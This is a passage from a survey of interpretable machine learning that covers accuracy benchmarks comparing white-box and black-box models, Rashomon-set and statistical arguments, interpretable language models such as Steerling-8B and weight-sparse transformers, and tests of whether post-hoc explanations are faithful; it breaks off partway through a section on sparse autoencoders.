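In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested two white-box models and several black boxes on seven datasets. The table compares the white-box models, logistic regression and a decision tree, with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. The last column shows how far the better white-box model was behind XGBoost.

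| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Customers who leave | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| High incomes | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Forest types | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Phases of a gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

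On credit risk, logistic regression is so close to XGBoost that the difference could be chance, since the dataset has only 1,000 borrowers. On car ratings, logistic regression scores 0.358 and XGBoost scores 0.974. A decision tree, which is also a white-box model, scores 0.932 on the same data, so most of that gap comes from choosing the wrong white-box model. Gestures are the clearest case where interpretability lowers accuracy, because both white-box models score far below XGBoost.

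The gap on cars looks larger than it is for two reasons. First, the scores are averages of the F1 for each category, so missing rare categories lowers a model's score a lot. If one of four categories covers 70% of the cases, a model that always predicts it is right 70% of the time but scores only 0.21. Second, Elhadri and colleagues tuned four settings for XGBoost but only the number of training steps for logistic regression.

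Elhadri and colleagues counted every tree as interpretable, even though they allowed up to 20 levels of questions, enough for a million end points. The forest dataset has 581,012 rows, so a tree that scores 0.844 on it may be far too large for anyone to read.

An invented example shows how a linear model can fail where a small tree succeeds. Suppose a medicine cures younger patients but makes older ones worse, while untreated older patients recover and untreated younger ones do not. If all four combinations are equally common, any model that only adds one contribution for age and one for the medicine gets at least one of the four wrong, so it is right at most 75% of the time. A two-level tree gets all four right, as does an additive model with one extra term for the combination of age and medicine. Choosing a readable model therefore loses no accuracy in this case, provided the developer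 allows for the interaction.

Such repairs are harder when an effect depends on many inputs at once, because a chart of a five-way interaction would be unreadable. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models lose accuracy on datasets where these interactions dominate, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones.

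Elhadri and colleagues built XNNTab to combine a neural network's accuracy with readable parts. They train an ordinary neural network, then use a second network to break up its internal activity into separate features. Another program looks for a short rule that describes the cases in which each feature is most active. One rule for predicting incomes, for example, covers people aged 20 or under who work 24 hours a week or less. The final prediction is a weighted sum of the features. XNNTab scored 0.700 on credit risk, 0.955 on cars and 0.634 on gestures, where it almost matched XGBoost.

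XNNTab is better described as grey-box than as fully interpretable, the term Elhadri and colleagues use. Users can inspect the weighted sum, but a neural network computes the features, and the rules are approximate labels added afterwards. The rule about young part-time workers covers only 43% of the cases in which its feature is highly active, and Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no rule. A typical credit decision involves 19 active features and a typical forest decision 115, so explanations would be long even if every rule were perfect.

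### Foundation models for tables

A tabular foundation model is a large neural network already trained on many tables, often synthetic ones. A bank, for example, can give it the records of earlier borrowers together with a new applicant's, and it predicts the applicant's outcome without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares one of these models, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of datasets. CatBoost is another program for boosted trees, and TICL³ is the paper's own model. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

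| Datasets in collection | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | CatBoost | TICL³ | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| 38 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| 181 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| 98 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.3 | 83.9 |

The explainable boosting machine matches CatBoost on two of the collections and is one or two points behind on the others, which fits the earlier benchmarks. But it is 1.4 to 5.1 points behind the foundation model. A white-box model that matched the best black box a few years ago may no longer do so, so any conclusion about the trade-off between accuracy and explainability should include the date of the comparison. Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, so their figures may not hold for a bank with a million customers.

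TICL³ is designed to keep most of the foundation model's accuracy in a form people can read. It first fits one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole table. For each new applicant, it then uses the foundation model's internal representation to find the 400 most similar earlier cases, and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. Adding the two models' weights gives a single linear formula for that applicant. This formula makes the prediction, whereas SHAP and LIME explain predictions that another model has already made.

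Over all 386 comparisons, TICL³ was 1.1 points behind the foundation model. TICL³ gets much of its accuracy from the step that people cannot follow. On ten of the datasets, the correction from similar cases raised accuracy from 76.1% with the shared linear model alone to 89.9%. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that the weights do not show how an input affected the choice of similar cases. For example, a loan applicant's age could have a weight of zero and still change the decision by changing which earlier borrowers the model uses.

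Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, explain predictions by pointing to earlier cases instead of inputs. They replace the last step of a foundation model with a weighted average of known outcomes:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i\, y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if earlier borrower $i$ defaulted and 0 if not, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. If four borrowers have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and only the first two defaulted, the predicted risk is 0.7. A loan officer could look up those four files and judge whether the comparison is sensible.

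On 55 datasets, the best versions were right 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the original model. However, their weights were spread over the equivalent of 29% of the training rows, or 2,900 files in a table of 10,000 borrowers. When Miftachov and colleagues limited the average to the five nearest cases, accuracy fell to 81.3%. That is a small loss for an explanation short enough to read, but a loan officer would still not know why the network considered those five borrowers similar.

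### Why a simple model often exists

Breiman named the existence of many equally accurate models after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best:

$$\{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

$F$ contains every model under consideration, $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$, $f^*$ is the best model, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin, perhaps one percentage point.

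A large Rashomon set is likely to include a simple model. Suppose one model in 1,000 is simple enough to read, and that simplicity is unrelated to accuracy. A Rashomon set of 100 models then has about a 10% chance of containing a readable one. With 10,000 models, the chance that none is readable is less than one in 20,000. Lesia Semenova and Rudin turned this idea into a theoretical tool for identifying problems that have simple, accurate models.

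The weak point in the argument is the assumption that simplicity is unrelated to accuracy. In the medicine example, many networks might predict perfectly, but no purely additive model can, because every accurate model has to include the interaction. The argument works if simple models are spread widely enough that most accurate models have a simple one close by.

Rashomon sets should be larger when outcomes depend heavily on chance, since no model can then be much more accurate than the rest. Whether someone is arrested again, for example, depends on many events that no record contains. This may help explain why a list of three rules can predict arrests about as well as COMPAS.

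### When readability must cost accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has judged each possible model readable or not, and that the training program must then choose among the readable ones. The error of a trained model $\hat{h}$ from a class $H$ has two parts:

$$R(\hat{h}) = R^*(H) + \left[R(\hat{h}) - R^*(H)\right]$$

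The approximation error, $R^*(H)$, is the error of the best model in the class. The estimation error, in brackets, is the extra error from picking a worse model because the sample is limited. Restricting the choice to readable models cannot reduce the approximation error, because every readable model was already available. But it can reduce the estimation error, because a program with fewer models to choose from is less likely to pick one that fits chance patterns in the data.

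With invented numbers, a bank's choice between scorecards and neural networks might look like this:

| | Approximation error | Total error with 200 records | Total error with 200,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecards | 12% | 12 + 3 = 15% | 12 + 0.1 = 12.1% |
| Neural networks | 10% | 10 + 8 = 18% | 10 + 0.3 = 10.3% |

The scorecard is more accurate than the less readable model with 200 records and less accurate with 200,000. In general, requiring a readable model must reduce accuracy if the best readable model is worse than the best model overall and there are enough data to make estimation errors negligible. If some readable model is as good as any other, accuracy need not fall, however much data the bank collects. Both sides of the dispute over whether readability reduces accuracy can therefore cite real examples without contradicting each other.

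A simple model is not always more accurate than a complex one on a small dataset. Estimation error is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many cases reduce it to a tenth. When a class of models contains an almost perfect one, the error can instead be inversely proportional to the number of cases itself, so even a complex model may need little data.

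Even if an accurate readable model exists, finding it may be impractical. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules that output yes if at least one of three combinations of conditions holds. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient program can always learn such a rule and state it in that form. An efficient program can learn the rule if it may state it as a long list of conditions that must all hold. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, that list could draw on up to 64,000 conditions. It gives exactly the same answers as the short rule but is much harder to read.

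The theory, like the DARPA chart, treats the data as fixed. Rudin's colleagues in New York used what they learned from their models to change the data, which could lower both kinds of error.

### Accuracy tested, understanding assumed

These benchmarks test accuracy carefully but mostly assume interpretability. The 2022 benchmark relied on the limit of seven elements. Billa and colleagues counted weights in linear models and branching points in trees, and did not try to compare readability between the two. Kruschel and colleagues judged interpretability themselves by looking at their models' charts. Schneider and Thomas, in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, score a model by how many inputs it uses, how many of them interact and how many have effects that both rise and fall. The scorecard with anonymous inputs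 could get the top score on all of these measures. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* is an exception, since it measures the trade-off in a user study of five algorithms on four datasets.

Benchmarks also don't account for mistakes staff make when entering data. Rudin notes that typing errors are common when staff fill in the long COMPAS survey. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 4% of forms with four. A long model could therefore score a point higher on a benchmark and lose that advantage in an office where people fill in the forms by hand.

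## Training experiments with readable language models

White-box models do well on tables partly because each column already means something, but text has no such columns. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's language models. For each position in the text, the transformer produces a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that summarizes the token and its context. The last step resembles a scorecard. The model multiplies these numbers by weights and adds up the results to get a score for every token it could write, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to appear. But unlike the lines of a scorecard, the numbers in a hidden state have no names, and the model uses billions of weights to compute them.

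Inspecting single neurons does little to explain how a language model works. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that neurons activate in unpredictable patterns that match no human concept. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

Researchers can try to recover a language model's concepts after training with tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders, or ask the model to write out its reasoning. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing makes these explanations match the model's computation. They propose instead to train a model whose output has to pass through parts that people can read.

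### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck, a neural network scores the input on named concepts, and a simple function computes the output from those scores alone. Suppose a bank wants to know which letters to send to its complaints department. For one letter, the network might score "reports an error" at 0.9, "asks for money back" at 0.8 and "thanks the staff" at 0.1. If the function weights these scores by 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, the total is 0.45 + 0.32 − 0.03 = 0.74, and a clerk can see which concepts produced it.

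Training needs examples labelled with both the concepts and the right answer. The program then reduces the errors in the concept scores and in the final output at the same time.

The design has two well-known weaknesses. The first is that the model can't use information the concept list doesn't cover, such as a threat of legal action in a letter when the list has no concept for threats. Later versions therefore add a side channel for whatever the list misses, which restores accuracy but lets part of the decision bypass the named concepts. The second weakness is leakage, where a concept score carries information that its name doesn't mention. For example, the score for "thanks the staff" might also rise slightly whenever the writer is a woman. A clerk who trusted the label would then misread the score, even though the arithmetic was correct.

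### How Steerling-8B splits a score

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model with a concept bottleneck. No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues built one. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had another language model tag each passage. They grouped similar tags, threw out incoherent groups and merged duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad topics to narrow technical ideas. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages. The labels apply to whole passages, so Steerling-8B had to learn which words express a concept.

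The bottleneck sits between the transformer and the final scoring step. It divides the hidden state $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the sum of the named concepts, each multiplied by how active it is, and $\hat{u}$ is the same kind of sum over about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model discovers during training. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever remains. Since the scoring step only multiplies and adds, every token's score divides in the same way. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, give the contribution of concept $i$ to token $y$ as

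$$C_{i,y} = w_i \,(v_i \cdot W_y)$$

where $w_i$ is the concept's activity, between 0 and 1, and $v_i \cdot W_y$ measures how strongly the concept favours that token. With invented numbers, the word "loan" after "The bank approved the" might get its score like this:

| Part | Activity | Support for "loan" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal lending | 0.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Banking regulation | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
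| Formal tone | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Residual | | | 0.8 |
| Score | | | 8.0 |

If "merger" scores 7.0, "loan" is about 2.7 times as likely, because each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If someone then sets "personal lending" to zero, the score for "loan" drops from 8.0 to 3.5. The score for "merger", to which the concept contributed perhaps 0.9, drops only to 6.1, so "merger" is now much more likely than "loan". In the finished model, up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to each score, so a real list can be much longer than this one.

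The split is always exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Anyone could split an ordinary language model's scores just as exactly by choosing arbitrary directions and calling the rest a residual, so exactness guarantees less than it seems to. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant residual would make the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To prevent this, their training program regularly switches the residual off and penalises large residuals.

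### Tracing outputs to words and training data

Steerling-8B also shows which words in the prompt mattered. To measure a word's influence, the software gradually changes the input from a blank to the actual word and adds up the effects on the output score. The blank is a familiar input because the training program hid a random share of the tokens and the model learned to predict them. Most language models have never learned to treat any input as a missing word, which makes it hard to test a word's influence by removing it.

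To find training data related to an output, the software searches an index of the 11 billion passages for those most similar to it. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), described these passages as the data that "drove the output", but Madsen and colleagues claim only similarity. They did not test whether the model would have written something else without those passages, which would require retraining it or reliably estimating what retraining would produce. The index also uses representations from a different model, so a small network translates Steerling-8B's representations into that model's before the search. A reader can use the results to find likely sources, but not to prove where a sentence came from.

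### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module to isolate its effect on performance. They tested two designs, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in blanks, and trained each version at four compute budgets with several model sizes per budget. The experiment covered three orders of magnitude of compute. At each budget, they compared the lowest loss each version reached, where loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text.

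Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary with the same title as the full paper, describes the result as a small, constant gap between parallel lines. The fitted curves are slightly more favourable to the concept models than that, because their loss falls faster as compute increases. Ten times the compute cut the loss of the next-token models by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them, and the loss of the blank-filling models by 11% and 15%, respectively.

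Much of that apparent advantage probably comes from the smallest models. Each concept model includes the full library, which makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B, so the handicap shrinks with scale. Steerling-8B had a loss of 2.72, close to the 2.61 that Madsen and colleagues predicted by fitting a curve that flattens out to the results from small models. Extending the straight line would have given 2.25. The experiment is good evidence against a penalty that grows with scale, at least over the range it covered. It does not determine the exact penalty at eight billion parameters, because there is no comparable model trained without concepts.

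Comparisons with other companies' models give a rougher idea. The scores below are averages over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

| Model | Training compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
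| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 10% behind them, as Madsen and colleagues report. It beats two older models that used twice its compute, but LLaDA, which also fills in blanks and used about twice the compute, scored ten points higher. Steerling-8B was further behind the other models after each developer trained its model to follow instructions. It averaged 33.6 on six tests, about a quarter below the 45.4 average of five of these competitors.

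The concept bottleneck may not explain the difference in scores, because the models also differ in their training data and methods. Madsen and colleagues found that they had mistakenly hidden too much of the text late in training and included too little mathematics and code. A further round of training that corrected both mistakes raised the average score on a similar set of tests by ten points. The table shows that a model with a concept bottleneck can be useful, but the controlled experiment gives better evidence of how much the bottleneck reduces performance.

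### Named and unnamed concepts

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 88% of Steerling-8B's scores, or 89% after instruction training. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so a high percentage means that the residual is small, but not that a person could read the explanation. In the invented example, the named concepts contribute 5.2 points, the unnamed one 2.0 and the residual 0.8, which gives 90%. If the named concepts had contributed 0.2 and the unnamed one 7.0, the figure would also be 90%, but the explanation would be almost useless.

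The residual is also harder to do without than the percentage suggests. Ismail and colleagues' earlier description did not include one, but when Madsen and colleagues left it out of a smaller model, performance fell enough that they kept it. Guide Labs reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests, so most of what it contains may matter only for some kinds of text.

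A named concept helps only if its name is right. Nine people looked at the words most typical of 100 concepts, without seeing the names. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and mostly noise in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5. The automatic labels averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and labels borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. This is decent evidence that the library describes the training text, at least where the words form a concept. But the raters judged only words from the text. To check the concepts inside Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues had a language model compare each label with the tokens its concept promotes most, and the average rating was about 3.8 out of 5.

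A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any effect on its decisions. The concepts do have an effect, because their contributions are part of the sum that produces each score. The objection still applies to leakage, where a concept carries information that its label doesn't describe. For example, "personal lending" may really add 4.5 points, but partly because of that other information.

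One check is to turn a concept up and see whether the text changes as the concept's name predicts. After the main training, the text often didn't change as predicted, and roughly a third of the concepts never became active however hard the researchers pushed. Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to respond to these controls. On scales from 0 to 2, the presence of the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 and the quality of the text from 0.97 to 1.06. Before this extra training, asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality. The controls work to some extent, but because the model was trained to respond to them, their success is weaker evidence of what the concepts do in ordinary text.

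Instruction training made the named and unnamed concepts overlap more, raising the measure of their dependence from 1.5 to 2.9. Switching off a named concept to remove a bad influence may therefore leave some of the same information in the unnamed ones.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI simplify the network by forcing most of its weights to zero, without naming any concepts in advance. After every training step, their program keeps only the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections and fewer ways to mix unrelated concepts.

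They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a separate program searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Conversely, disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

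The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the copied signal selects the matching closing mark.

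A second circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text and produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so the circuit closes both lists correctly. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close that list with one bracket. Gao and colleagues tried long lists and found this error in the full model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake nobody had looked for is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description of the circuit.

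These results come from easy cases. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to explain in detail because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The parts of the bracket circuit have hundreds of connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task beforehand. In more complex tasks, concepts are still spread across several parts.

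The drawbacks are also far greater than for Steerling-8B. At a fixed size, a sparser model predicts code less well. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights predicts better and has smaller circuits, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

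Later work extends the approach to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares two sparse models, OpenAI's coding model and one trained on simple stories, with ordinary models. A substantial share of the remaining weights in the sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the ordinary models. Some of these weights are more like the 0.25 on the scorecard in the earlier loan example than like a weight in the bank's neural network.

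### Other designs

Gao, Meng and colleagues' survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts readable designs into five families. These include concept bottlenecks, sparse networks, and models built from functions that people can inspect, such as the curves of a generalized additive model.

A fourth family of models represents different meanings separately. Backpack language models, for example, store several fixed sense vectors for each word, so "bank" might have one for money and one for rivers. The model predicts from a weighted sum of these vectors, and a developer can edit one sense without changing the others. But a sum of fixed senses may miss how words change each other's meaning.

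The fifth family divides the network into modules and uses a router to choose which modules process each input. Developers usually design the router to spread the work evenly, so a module may not specialise in a recognisable subject. Newer versions use hundreds of thousands of tiny modules, which can be more specialised but are harder to train because some get too little use.

According to the survey, researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale. The survey also says they usually measure substitutes for readability, such as how sparse a network is. A sparse network can still have parts that people can't interpret.

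### Where these models belong on the spectrum

Steerling-8B is a grey-box model. A person can read the final sum, apart from the unnamed concepts and the residual, but an ordinary transformer computes how active each concept is. The table above shows that "personal lending" added 4.5 points to "loan", but not how the network computed the concept's activity of 0.9. The software can identify the prompt words that influenced this activity, but they only partly explain it. Guide Labs calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model".

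A weight-sparse transformer is more transparent in one respect, because a person can follow its quotation-mark circuit from start to finish. The model is close to a white box for that task, but as a whole it still has far too many connections for anyone to read. It can also do much less than Steerling-8B.

Neither approach has reached the scale of the strongest language models. Madsen and colleagues expect the concept module to take up less than 1% of the parameters in a model of that size, but only because the concept library would stay the same size while the rest of the model grew. A more capable model might rely on many distinctions that the 33,732 named concepts don't cover, and these would end up among the unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues hope to expand the vocabulary to millions of concepts, which would make the labels harder to check.

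Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the strongest ordinary ones. They propose training sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and linking them to ordinary models through learned translations. In a first trial, they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to an ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second trial, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

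## Tests of explanations given for opaque models

The strongest language models are black boxes, and Leonelli (2026) points out in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. People who depend on such models may have to settle for post-hoc explanations. These make a model less opaque only if they are faithful, meaning that they match what the model computes.

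### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the black box, and people could use it instead. For example, a surrogate model that agrees with a bank's neural network on 90% of applicants misrepresents the network on the other 10%.

A surrogate can match a model's predictions and still misrepresent how the model makes them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has studied, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule based on race, which the original model does not use. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

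The philosopher Will Fleisher replies that an explanation can work like an idealised scientific model, which leaves things out on purpose. For example, the ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, but engineers still use it to predict pressure. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this reply in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

Fleisher's reply succeeds against the strongest form of Rudin's argument, because an incomplete explanation can still be true. For example, the statement "With one default instead of two, the network would have granted the loan" omits nearly everything about the network, yet the bank can confirm it by running the network once. But physicists know when the ideal gas law fails, such as at very high pressure. LIME's formula for a loan applicant comes with no information about where it fails, so someone has to find this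 out by testing.

### What a faithfulness test compares

Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for faithfulness. The explanation must correctly predict what happens when someone alters the input or the model, and training must have prepared the model for the altered version. In the loan example, LIME credited each default with 0.23, and removing one default lowered the network's score by that amount, from 0.65 to 0.42. Blanking out the applicant's income would be a less informative test if the network had not been trained on blanks, since its output might be arbitrary. Madsen and colleagues, who advocate building readability into training instead, conclude that post-hoc methods cannot guarantee either condition, a conclusion that does not establish how often the methods fail.

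A test's result also depends on what one takes the explanation to claim. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the term "faithfulness" does not specify this, and examines how a US bank proposed to choose the reasons it gives refused applicants. Suppose the bank with the scorecard gives two defaults and a low income as its reasons. By SHAP's measure these are the right reasons, because the defaults raised the applicant's score above the average by 0.40 and the low income raised it by 0.09. But an applicant might conclude that a higher income would have secured the loan, when the score would still have been 0.50 and the bank would still have refused.

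### Scrambling the model

Saliency maps explain an image-recognition network by highlighting the pixels that mattered most to its output. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, and a map seemed right if it highlighted the bird in a photo of a bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced a stricter test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that knowledge should change.

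Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. GradCAM passed the test, as did plain gradients, which measure how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the output. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result because the outline of the bird stayed visible, but whether a pixel counted for or against the answer soon bore no relation to the original map.

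In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, produced very similar pictures.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one object determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. This makes the original verdict on that method less certain, but judging maps by eye is still risky.

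Passing this test shows only that a saliency map depends on the model in some way. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for the same photo of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute. The maps show which part of the photo the network used, but not how the network used it.

### Methods that disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to the same predictions. They used a collection of news articles, a set of photos and two tables of data, and measured how often two methods chose the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same sign.

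For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank. On photos, LIME and SHAP ranked regions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods' rankings of single pixels were almost uncorrelated, at 0.001. Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

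Explanation methods can disagree and still all be correct, because they may measure different things. Take a loan applicant without a steady job. A method that reports the effect of getting one gives −0.10, while SHAP, which compares the applicant (0) with the average (0.8), gives −0.10 × (0 − 0.8) = +0.08. Both figures are correct, but a user who doesn't know what each method measures may choose between them as if they answered the same question.

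Some of the conflict is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If income and credit limit nearly always rise together, one network may rely mainly on income and an equally accurate one on credit limit. A faithful ranking has to change between the two networks, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. The only way to be both faithful and stable is to leave the two inputs unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. A bank that keeps one model for years can do without stability, but a bank that retrains every month may give similar applicants different reasons each time.

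### What attributions can't tell an applicant

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit on methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the contribution it would get on its own.

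In a hypothetical case, two networks estimate risk from income alone. Both have an average output of 0.30 and give 0.50 to an applicant who earns 900, so SHAP must attribute 0.20 to income in both cases. But if the applicant earned 1,000, one network's estimate would fall to 0.45 and the other's would rise to 0.55. The SHAP value gives the exact difference from the average output but doesn't show whether earning a little more would help the applicant.

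Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this happens in any sufficiently flexible class of models, including neural networks of reasonable size. No rule for reading the contributions can guarantee better results than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the input matters at all near this case. This result concerns the worst case, so SHAP may still work well on many real models. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with eight datasets. They cite a study of clinical trials in which contributions near zero were taken to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on the survival results, an inference that is not valid in general.

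This theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's formula describes the model only near one case. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for very simple functions of correlated inputs and shows that scoring groups of inputs together can avoid this limit.

Often the best remedy is to query the model directly. The bank could rerun the applicant with incomes of 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 and report the model's output for each. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated queries like these can outperform more complex methods, once someone has decided exactly what they want to know.

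Newer tests suggest that reliability varies a lot between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checked SHAP and LIME on many almost equally accurate models. On house-price data, both failed its faithfulness test 6% of the time. On wine-quality data, SHAP failed it 26% of the time and LIME 20%. A bank therefore can't rely on results from other datasets to hold for its own.

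People can also manipulate explanations, so an explanation from a company with something to hide needs an independent check.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers with access to a language model's internals can look for concepts in its hidden states using a probe, a simple model trained to predict some fact from a hidden state. Suppose a bank's language model processes letters from applicants, and a probe can predict from the hidden states whether the writer is a woman. The bank's model may not use that information when it recommends a decision. To find out, researchers would have to alter the information in the hidden states and see whether the recommendation changes.

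Madsen and colleagues cite several studies in which probes misled people. Some probes detected features that the model encoded but did not use, and others scored well even on randomised representations.

A sparse autoencoder looks for many concepts at once, without anyone naming them first. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state $h$ from a few entries in a large dictionary:

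$$h \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

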